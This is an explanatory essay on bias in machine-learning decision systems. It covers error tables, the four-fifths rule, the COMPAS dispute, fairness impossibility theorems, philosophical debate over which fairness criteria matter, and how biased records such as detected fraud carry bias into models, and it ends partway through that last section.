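# Bias in machine-learning outputs: why it persists, why results are trusted, and what oversight achieves

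## What bias in a learned model means

A learned model is a computer program that derives its rule for producing outputs from example data, instead of following rules that somebody wrote by hand. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and American courts use them to estimate whether a person under arrest will turn up for trial. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) add immigration detention, child-protection screening and welfare eligibility, and note that "bias" has become an overloaded word in the debate about all these uses. In the press it usually means that a model performs worse, without good reason, for a disadvantaged group. Statisticians and computer scientists use the word for other things, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

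### From past cases to a decision

Suppose an employer has a thousand applicants and time to interview about a quarter of them. Its files on past hires record their qualifications, experience, work-sample test results, and whether their manager rated them a good performer after twelve months. That rating is the label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. A fitting procedure searches for the rule that best predicts the label from the rest of the file. If 60 per cent of past hires with a certain certificate and a high test result earned good ratings, a new applicant with the same certificate and result gets a score of about 0.6.

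*v* stands for what the employer knows about an applicant and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 for a good performer and 0 for anyone else. The score *s* estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *V* = *v*), the probability of a good outcome given what the employer knows. A threshold *c* turns the score into a decision to recommend the applicant if *s* ≥ *c* and not otherwise. When a large language model rates CVs out of ten, its rating is the score and "interview everyone with a seven or more" sets the threshold, though a seven does not necessarily mean a 70 per cent chance of good performance.

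The score is a forecast, but choosing the threshold is a policy decision that depends on how much harm a wasted interview does compared with losing a good candidate, which the files don't show. Applying one threshold to everybody at least treats people with the same score the same way, which Mitchell and colleagues list as one definition of fairness. It also produces the greatest total benefit if the scores are close to the true probabilities and a mistake does equal harm whoever suffers it. The equal-harm condition often fails. In their example, refusing somebody a loan for their education probably does more damage than refusing somebody else a loan for a holiday home.

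### The error table

The model recommended 250 of the 1,000 applicants. Suppose the employer hired all 1,000 and found after a year that 200 of them were good performers.

| | Good performer | Not a good performer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not recommended | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

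The base rate is the share of applicants who would do well, 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of the other 800 whom the model recommended, 100 of them, or 12.5 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of the 200 good performers whom the model missed, 50 of them, or 25 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of the model's 250 recommendations that were right, 150 of them, or 60 per cent. Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 applicants whom the model judged correctly, 85 per cent, made up of the 150 it was right to recommend and the 700 it was right not to.

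"Positive" only means that the model flagged the case. Being flagged helps a job applicant but hurts someone in a fraud investigation, where a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

The same hundred mistaken recommendations are 12.5% of 800 but 40% of 250, so it matters which figure a vendor publishes. Mitchell and colleagues connect the choice to point of view. A good candidate wants to know how often the model rejects people like her, which is the false negative rate. The employer knows who was recommended but not yet how they will perform, so it wants the positive predictive value, which is the share of recommended candidates who are actually good.

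Accuracy is the figure most people ask for, but it can be the least informative. A program that rejected every applicant would be 80 per cent accurate here, because 80 per cent would not have done well. If the employer raises the threshold until the model recommends only 120 people, 90 of them good performers, accuracy rises from 85 to 86 per cent and the positive predictive value rises to 75 per cent, but the number of good candidates missed goes from 50 to 110.

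Real employers do not hire everyone, so they never find out how the 750 would have performed. The bottom row of the table stays blank, and of the five figures above, only the positive predictive value can be calculated from ordinary personnel records. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap in lending, where nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and in pretrial detention, where a person in jail has no opportunity to be rearrested. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

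A further condition, calibration within groups, applies to the score itself, before any threshold. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their group, and at a rate equal to the score: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*, where *A* is the group. Among applicants with a score of 0.6, for example, 60 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women should turn out to be good performers. This condition can be met by a score that is no help in choosing anyone. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women would do well, a program that gives every applicant a 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. Where base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score that meets this condition will generally fail other conditions that sound just as reasonable.

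### The four-fifths rule

If the thousand applicants were 600 men and 400 women, and the model recommended 180 men and 70 women, the selection rates would be 30 per cent and 17.5 per cent. This is a group disparity, a difference between groups in selection rates, error rates or the meaning of a score. American employment practice has a rule of thumb for when a disparity in selection rates deserves attention.

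The rule grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to success in the job, and both disproportionately disqualified black applicants and employees. The Court held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts that in 1978 four federal bodies jointly adopted guidelines on tests and other selection procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work.

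Under the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the section of those guidelines on selection rates, federal agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, the women's rate is 58 per cent of the men's. If the men's rate stayed the same, the model would have to recommend 96 women instead of 70 to reach 80 per cent.

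The basic test does not require statistical significance, but the guidelines consider it as a qualification. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's, but the gap is one person, and the guidelines allow agencies to disregard differences based on such small numbers. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact when the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Adverse impact also does not settle the legal question, because the guidelines let an employer keep a procedure that it has validated, meaning shown to be related to job performance.

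The comparison doesn't require knowing who would have performed well, so it is easy to apply despite the blank row in the table. But an employer could easily pass it with a poor selection process, such as choosing men carefully and women at random.

The rule's legal basis is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that they provide for liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. It still accepted that statistics could be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The EEOC intends to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule on its interpretive guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January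 2027. The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, is unchanged, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims.

### Three senses of "bias"

Computer scientists use "inductive bias" to mean the preference every learner needs to choose between models that fit its data equally well. The term implies no moral judgment. Suppose the employer's files show that people with test results of 40, 60 and 80 succeeded 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A straight line through these three points gives an applicant with a result of 70 a score of 50 per cent. A curve through the same points could dip to 10 per cent at 70. Both fit the files equally well, so the fitting procedure must have some preference, such as for straight lines, smooth curves or rules with few variables. If chances of success really do rise in a straight line, for men and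 women alike, a preference for straight lines leads to correct scores.

Statistical bias is systematic error, which runs in one direction instead of cancelling out. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to faulty measurement and to samples that do not represent the people the model will judge. It need not favour any group. If managers in the years covered by the files gave generous ratings, every score might come out ten points too high, for women as much as for men. An employer who interviews the 250 highest scorers would still pick the same people as with correct scores, but one who interviews everybody above 0.5 would see some people whose correct scores fall below that cutoff.

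In public argument, bias usually means a disparity between groups that people judge unfair, which can arise without any statistical error. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people live further from the centre and lose time to traffic and unreliable trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the model will give them lower scores, even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects. The clock-in records and the forecasts of lateness may all be correct. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that perfect measurement would remove the statistical bias from crime data but not the objection that crime rates reflect social injustice, including in how a society defines crime.

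People can accept every number and still disagree about whether such a disparity is unfair. A bakery that opens at six might reply that the job requires punctuality. The dispute over the 1978 guidelines is likewise about when a difference in rates should count against an employer, not whether the difference exists.

The senses can also coincide. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records are a poor measure of offending, and the error and the injustice have a common source. But the remedies differ. A model needs inductive bias to generalise, so that bias can't be eliminated. Better samples and better measurement reduce statistical error. Mitchell and colleagues allow that there may be no technical solution for unfairness that the data record accurately.

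### Where disparity enters

Most of the points at which disparity can enter come before anyone runs the model. The employer chooses a target, such as punctuality. It assembles data, which may leave out the people it never hired or carry labels that earlier managers skewed. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so bank records understate how reliably their members repay. The developer then picks a type of model and its variables. Two types fitted to the same data can produce different gaps between groups, and changing the variables can reverse the ranking of two applicants. Deleting the column for ethnicity does not solve the problem, because another column, such as postcode, can act as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. The choice of threshold can also affect groups differently, since a small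 rise in the cut-off does the most harm to a group whose scores bunch just above it. Disparity can also enter when the model is used. A recruiter who is free to overrule it may not do so, for want of time or skill or because following the computer feels safer. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the usual term, automation bias, for the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. This is a fourth sense of "bias", and it refers to a fault in people.

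### An older subject

In the 1960s, psychologists were already arguing about most of these questions as they applied to tests. A test that selects students or workers also compares a score with a threshold, and the civil rights movement made the fairness of such tests a public issue. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), which draws lessons from that period for machine learning, cites Philip Ash's 1966 article on what the Civil Rights Act implied for psychological assessment in industry, and research on the validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test for black and white students at integrated colleges. Researchers proposed competing definitions of a fair test, found no agreed way to choose among them, and had largely abandoned the debate by the end of the 1970s. The debate revived on a large scale only after 2016, when learned models had spread into courts and lending.

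In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to sort applications, using its admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and against people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the *British Medical Journal*, which concluded that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Its label was the past decisions of the school's own selectors, and by that measure the program worked.

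### Three questions and the evidence for them

The medical school's program raises questions that researchers have studied ever since, including why bias persists even when developers try to remove it. Mathematical proofs help explain this by showing which fairness conditions no model can meet together. Analysis of training data shows what bias the records introduce, controlled tests show what a model does when researchers vary one detail of a case, and outcome data show what happened to people once a system was in use.

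Researchers also study why people trust the results. Surveys record what the public and officials say they believe about algorithmic decisions, which may differ from how they act. Experiments give people algorithmic advice and measure how far they follow it, usually with little at stake. In field studies, researchers observe judges, recruiters and admissions staff at work, where the stakes are real but causes are harder to isolate.

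The remaining question is what oversight achieves. Oversight includes human review, in which a person can accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect, and audits, in which the owner or an outsider examines a model or its outcomes for errors and disparities. Field studies also show how often reviewers depart from a recommendation and whether doing so improves the decision. Case reports describe what happened when an institution treated a wrong result as fact, though they cover only the failures that came to light. Legal and audit records show whether organisations carried out the checks the law required, and what they disclosed when they did.

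## Mathematical proofs: which fairness conditions cannot hold together

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score widely used in American courts was biased against black defendants. A company then named Northpointe made the score, which was called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It rated defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit a new offence within two years. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

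ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labelled medium or high, as a flag. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 defendants, including these:

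| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have received a low score.

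Northpointe replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong rates. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both races. Outside researchers also found that defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica answered that things looked very different from the defendants' position, particularly for those the score had wrongly classed as future criminals. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a later survey in *Communications of the ACM*, the two sides disagreed about how to measure racial bias, not about the facts.

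*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that an error in assembling ProPublica's two-year sample had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The base rates quoted in the academic literature for Broward County, 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, come from the uncorrected data and are probably too high.

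### Why the error rates differed

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the figures on the two sides. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have the outcome. The model flags all of these except the share it misses, the false negative rate (FNR), which leaves *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives. The positive predictive value (PPV) then determines how many false positives come with them. At a PPV of 80 per cent there is one wrong flag for every four right ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each right one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

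FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If an imperfect model has the same PPV and the same FNR in two groups with different base rates, everything on the right is equal except *p*, and the false positive rates have to differ. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and the model has a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both:

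| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Of these, missed | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Positive predictive value | 300/375 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

Among people who do not have the outcome, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. A developer who wants to close this gap has to give up either equal PPV or equal false negative rates. If group B's false positive rate is raised to 15 per cent, the group gets 120 wrong flags alongside its 120 right ones, and its PPV falls to 50 per cent. If group A's rate is lowered to 3.75 per cent and its PPV is kept the same, the group gets about 19 wrong flags and 75 right ones. The model then misses 425 of the 500 people in group A who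 have the outcome, instead of 200.

The same calculation can be applied to COMPAS, which had a PPV of 61 per cent and an FNR of 37 per cent over all defendants. If it had achieved those figures for both races, the Broward base rates would still have produced false positive rates of about 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. That gap is 16 points, compared with the 21 points ProPublica observed.

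Chouldechova found unequal error rates for black and white defendants at every cut-off. Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, therefore does not remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high-risk, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high-risk.

The gap can cause harm even though it can be explained. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added twelve months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

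### The theorem for scores

A threshold discards information, since a 5 and a 10 both become a flag, and one might hope that the conflict would disappear if judges worked with the scores themselves. It does not, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved at about the same time. They considered three conditions on a score between 0 and 1:

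- Calibration within groups: in both groups, people have the outcome at the rate their score states.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group. Without balance, people in one group get higher scores than people in the other who behave the same way. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

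Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*. For example, if ten people have a calibrated score of 0.6, six of them have the outcome, and their scores add up to six. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. The group's average is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, and setting this equal to *p* gives (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Suppose one group has a base rate of 50 per cent and another has a base rate of 20 per cent. Then *x* must equal 1 − *y* in the first group and a quarter of 1 − *y* in the second. Balance requires the same *x* and *y* in both groups, and the only values that satisfy both equations are *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

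Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone the same score. They also prove that any score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it also applies to a judge's or a loan officer's own estimates.

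### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Much of the later literature groups conditions like these under three headings. Independence means that scores have the same distribution in both groups. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of it, applied at a single threshold. Separation means that scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and ProPublica complained that COMPAS lacked it. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their group, and Northpointe relied on it. Calibration within groups is stricter than sufficiency because it also requires that rate to match the score.

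*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no score can satisfy any two of these fairness conditions at once unless it is useless or perfect. The example with groups of 1,000 shows why.

Independence conflicts with sufficiency when the groups' base rates differ. If the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, a calibrated score must average 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. Independence requires the averages to match, so even a perfect score cannot satisfy both conditions.

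Independence conflicts with separation when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose the model flags 60 per cent of people with the outcome and 15 per cent of people without it, in both groups. It flags 375 people in group A and 240 in group B, because more people in group A have the outcome. The totals would match only if the model flagged people with and without the outcome at the same rate, and then a flag would give no information about the outcome.

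The conflict between separation and sufficiency is essentially the one that Kleinberg and colleagues found, and only a perfect score avoids it.

### The Pokémon theorem

These results concern particular combinations of conditions. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist is enough to certify a model as fair.

In their framework, a fairness criterion takes some function *c* of a person's record *X* and compares its average in the two groups. If *c* is 1 for people the model recommends and 0 for everyone else, for example, the criterion compares selection rates. The theorem is that if the groups' records differ in distribution, then however many criteria *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ a model has passed, there is always another *c* for which

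E[*c*(*X*) | group A] ≠ E[*c*(*X*) | group B]

where E stands for the average. Suppose everyone in group A has five years of experience, while half of group B have none and half have ten. Average experience is equal, but the share with more than eight years is not. Adding that share to the checklist would catch this pair of groups and miss others. To show that some pair always escapes, Matsui Smola and Smola divide the possible records into *m* + 2 cells and adjust how much of group B falls into each. Passing *m* criteria, and keeping the shares adding up to 100 per cent, imposes *m* + 1 equations on *m* + 2 unknowns. Some adjustment therefore always goes unnoticed. The argument works even when base rates are equal.

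The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about fairness depends on counting every comparison of this kind as a fairness criterion. The criterion the model violates is the function that best tells the two groups apart. If an employer's files recorded shoe size, the difference in average shoe size between men and women would count as a violation even for a model that ignored shoe size. Identical records would guarantee that every comparison came out equal, as long as the model did not use the group itself, but the proof does not show that fairness requires identical records. Matsui Smola and Smola accept in an appendix that whether a detected difference matters for a particular decision "depends on the application".

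They also show that a finite checklist can certify narrower claims. For a yes-or-no decision, one comparison settles whether selection rates are equal, and two more settle whether error rates are. If records can take only a finite number of values, a finite number of checks covers everything. In their experiment on the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after only two criteria was too small to measure, although these were the criteria they had computed to be most informative, not the familiar fairness measures. The theorem gives auditors good reason not to treat a passed checklist as evidence about anything not on it, but it does not show that every model is unfair.

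### Scrubbed features and the frontier

In fair representation learning, developers convert each record into new features that hide the person's group but still predict the outcome, so that any model built on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this cannot fully succeed when base rates differ, because features that satisfy both independence and separation then carry no predictive signal. Anything that predicts the outcome will be more common in the group where the outcome is more common, so it reveals some information about the group. The model above flagged 375 people in one group and 240 in the other for the same reason.

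Partial scrubbing is possible, and the theorem puts a price on it. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap between the groups' selection rates, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in their true positive and false positive rates. Let the signal be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate within a group. Then

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ|

The model that flags 60 per cent of people with the outcome and 15 per cent of people without it has a signal of 45 points, the difference between those two rates. When two groups' base rates are 30 points apart, the gaps between the groups in selection and error rates must add up to at least 13.5 points, which is 30 per cent of 45. The model selects 37.5 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of the other, a gap of 13.5 points, and its error rates are the same for both groups, so its total gap is exactly the minimum.

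At ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS's selection rates differed by 24 points and its false positive rates by 21, a total of 45. The bound requires a total of only about 3.5, because COMPAS's signal was at most 29 points and the base rates were 12 points apart. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which base rates accounted for most of the gap in false positives, because that calculation held predictive value equal between the races. The frontier counts only departures from independence and separation, so a model gets no credit for sufficiency. The decision rules that Matsui Smola and Smola use to reach the frontier set a separate, partly random threshold for each group, so a court that adopted them would sometimes detain a white defendant and release a black defendant with the same score.

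### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a court can keep its scores calibrated, use one threshold for everybody, and still make errors at equal rates across groups. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, which require calibration and equal error rates of the same output, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision.

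The rule with a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 15 per cent in both groups flags 375 people in group A, of whom 300 have the outcome. Of the 625 people it leaves unflagged, 200 have the outcome. In group B, 120 of the 240 flagged people and 80 of the 760 unflagged people have the outcome. If each person's score is the outcome rate among the flagged or unflagged people in their group, the scores are 0.8 and 0.32 in group A and 0.5 and about 0.11 in group B. These scores are calibrated by construction, and flagging everyone who scores at least 0.5 reproduces the original flags with their equal error rates.

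This result does not contradict any of the theorems. Balance for the positive class does not hold, because the average score among people with the outcome is 0.61 in group A and 0.34 in group B. Flags are correct 80 per cent of the time in group A and 50 per cent of the time in group B, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that predictive values must differ in this way. The method also uses group membership to construct the score, so it treats the groups differently in the score instead of in the threshold.

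The method works only if flagged people in each group have the outcome at least as often as the threshold states, and unflagged people less often. At a threshold of 0.6, group B's flagged people would not meet this condition. The developer would need more informative data, good enough, for instance, to lower the groups' shared false positive rate from 15 to 10 per cent. Reich and Vijaykumar report that the method removed the error disparities in COMPAS while preserving calibration. But it relies on the decision-maker applying the threshold mechanically, which judges are not required to do.

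*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* also proposes letting the model pass some cases to a person. If the cases the model keeps have the same base rate in both groups, it can meet all the fairness conditions on those cases. The theorem still applies to the person's decisions on the rest.

### How large the disparity has to be

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few practitioners insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to differ by a few points, and counted the arithmetically possible combinations of rates. With a tolerance of five points, they found many wherever base rates were less than 20 points apart. This is because, under Chouldechova's identity, closer base rates bring the error rates closer together. If group B's base rate were 40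 per cent instead of 20, its false positive rate would be 10 per cent against group A's 15, which is within the tolerance. *The Possibility of Fairness* is compatible with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which does not determine how close to equal the base rates must be for a given tolerance.

Bell and colleagues used five real datasets, covering school examinations, loans, diabetes and census records. In each, they used an optimisation program to search for a list of people to select that would nearly satisfy all three conditions without losing predictive value. Fourteen of the sixteen combinations of outcome and group in their main results had such a list for at least some list sizes. The two failures were both in Ukrainian examination results. One of them compared girls and boys, whose base rates were only about six points apart but very low, at 4 and 11 per cent.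 The conditions are easiest to meet when base rates are near 50 per cent. They are harder to meet when researchers divide people by race and sex together, because this can widen the gaps between base rates but cannot narrow them.

These results are too encouraging for someone building a model, because the program had everybody's true outcome when it chose the list. A list that satisfies the conditions may exist without any model being able to find it from the information available beforehand. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, present a method closer to practice, which adjusts a model's outputs, and report small violations of all three conditions with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites another study, of 18 datasets, to support the view that the trade-off is often smaller in practice than the impossibility results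 suggest.

A tolerance in percentage points also hides large relative differences when the outcome is rare. With base rates of 10 and 2 per cent, and the same PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates would be 1.7 and 0.3 per cent. The gap of less than 1.5 percentage points would pass Bell and colleagues' test, but people without the outcome would be more than five times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, which would matter in a fraud investigation covering a million people.

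### Which condition should give way

If the conditions conflict, some of them may never have been requirements of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, but they know their stride lengths, which predict height equally well for men and women, and they exclude everyone whose stride is above a certain length. This excludes 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men who are short enough to go. The false positive rates are therefore 20 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, yet no man was treated worse than a woman with the same stride. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

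Long considers a procedure fair if its thresholds give proper weight to the interests of each person who might suffer a wrong decision. Once the thresholds are right, he thinks calibration is necessary for fairness and equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient. He imagines a variation on COMPAS in which officials give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a black defendant to have a higher score than a white defendant to receive the payment. Long concludes that false positive rates are the wrong way to judge whether the actual use of COMPAS is fair, but he does not conclude that it is fair.

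Long's argument is weakest in assuming that the same threshold is appropriate for every group. If a month in jail harms people in one group more, perhaps because they are more likely to lose a job or a home, then giving proper weight to their interests could justify a higher threshold for that group. Long's argument would then no longer support a single threshold, though it still would not make equal error rates the goal.

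Brian Hedden extends the criticism to most of the other criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his example, people hold coins of varying bias, each coin has its true chance of heads written on it, and a program predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. Nobody could make a better or fairer prediction. Suppose the people are divided between two rooms. In room A, half the coins have a 90 per cent chance of heads and half have 10 per cent, while in room B the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. On average half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 10 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and the predictive values are 90 and 60 per cent. With other mixtures of coins, selection rates differ too. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair program can violate nearly all the statistical criteria,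 and that only calibration within groups might be a requirement of fairness.

The example is a convincing argument against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. It is less informative about courts, where defendants have no label stating their true chance of reoffending. Predictions may also be less certain for one group because an institution chose to collect worse data about it. Room B's higher error rates result from bad luck with coins, but a bank that knows less about immigrants than about other customers could collect better data about them.

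Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that fairness requires calibration in some settings but not in others. They start from a philosophical definition on which a person suffers discrimination only if she is treated worse because she belongs to a socially significant group, and treatment of that kind leaves the group worse off. They then compare two cases in which the same score means different things for different groups. In the first, people receive recommendations based on the scores, and those in one group can expect to do worse as a result, which Loi and Heitz call discrimination. In the second, they see no discrimination, because a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores in a way that equalizes error rates, and neither group ends up worse off in the circumstances they describe.

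They also report the argument that equal error rates matter because unequal ones can show that an institution cares more about wrongly punishing members of one group than members of another. This is compatible with Hedden's example, because the argument is only that the rates sometimes matter. On these arguments, equal error rates are a poor universal test, but a large gap is still a reason to examine the thresholds and data behind it. The case for calibration is stronger when people act on the score itself, as when a judge reads a 7 as a certain level of risk.

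ProPublica's reporters maintained that Northpointe had made a choice when it put calibration first, and the proofs support them on that point. The proofs show that at least one fairness condition must fail when base rates differ, but not which one it should be. They also assume that the recorded outcome is correct. The Broward base rates of 51 and 39 per cent are rates of rearrest, which may not match how often people in each group offend.

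## Analysis of training data: how records carry bias into a model

Another family of theorems concerns inductive bias. People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that any program that learns from data must be biased, but the theorems do not show that a model must treat anyone unfairly.

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who pointed out in 1980 that a program with no preference among the rules that fit its examples can only repeat those examples. He used "bias" to mean anything besides the examples that leads a program to choose one rule over another. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) recounts his list of useful biases, which includes factual knowledge of the subject and a preference for simple rules.

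Wolpert (1996) stated this point mathematically in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and the results became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Roughly, for any two learning procedures, each makes fewer errors than the other on new cases for equally many possible patterns. This holds even if one procedure picks the method that did best on held-back data and the other picks the method that did worst.

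Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe a program that predicts each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction rule is right on all three days in one sequence, on two days in three sequences, on one day in three sequences and on no days in one. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average. But treating them as equally likely means assuming that the past is no guide to the future, in which case nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker conclusion that no procedure using data alone succeeds in every possible world, so each must have some inductive bias.

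Every learner needs bias in Mitchell's sense, but this doesn't make every model unfair. The argument that it does switches to the everyday sense of the word, in which bias is unfair. The oatmeal program needs inductive bias as much as a hiring program does, but it can't discriminate against anyone. Waters and Honenberger note that the argument shows bias only in a "very limited sense". Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, quotes a 2023 textbook that moves directly from inductive inference to the conclusion that models are "deeply value-laden". He thinks this is too quick, because a designer can choose assumptions for their likely accuracy. For example, the designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits assumed that a shape worth detecting in one part of an image was worth detecting elsewhere. Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations enter in practice, such as the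 computing power required and the choice of how to measure error, but he bases this on how people build models, not on the theorems.

A particular inductive bias can still cause a disparity. If a developer uses one straight line for all applicants, the line will mostly fit the largest group and may misjudge a smaller one. An inductive bias can also prevent a disparity. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a general way to reduce unwanted bias in the result, which is to increase inductive bias by restricting the rules a learner may choose from. Whether a model is unfair therefore depends on its particular assumptions and records.

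### Records of detected fraud

A benefits agency has two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 20 per cent of each group commit fraud. The agency's checks detect 80 per cent of the fraud in group A but only 40 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fraud on record | 160 (16%) | 80 (8%) |
| Fraud not on record | 40 | 120 |

The label is recorded fraud, so a model that fits the records perfectly gives group A an average score of 0.16 and group B an average of 0.08. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make these estimates more precise.

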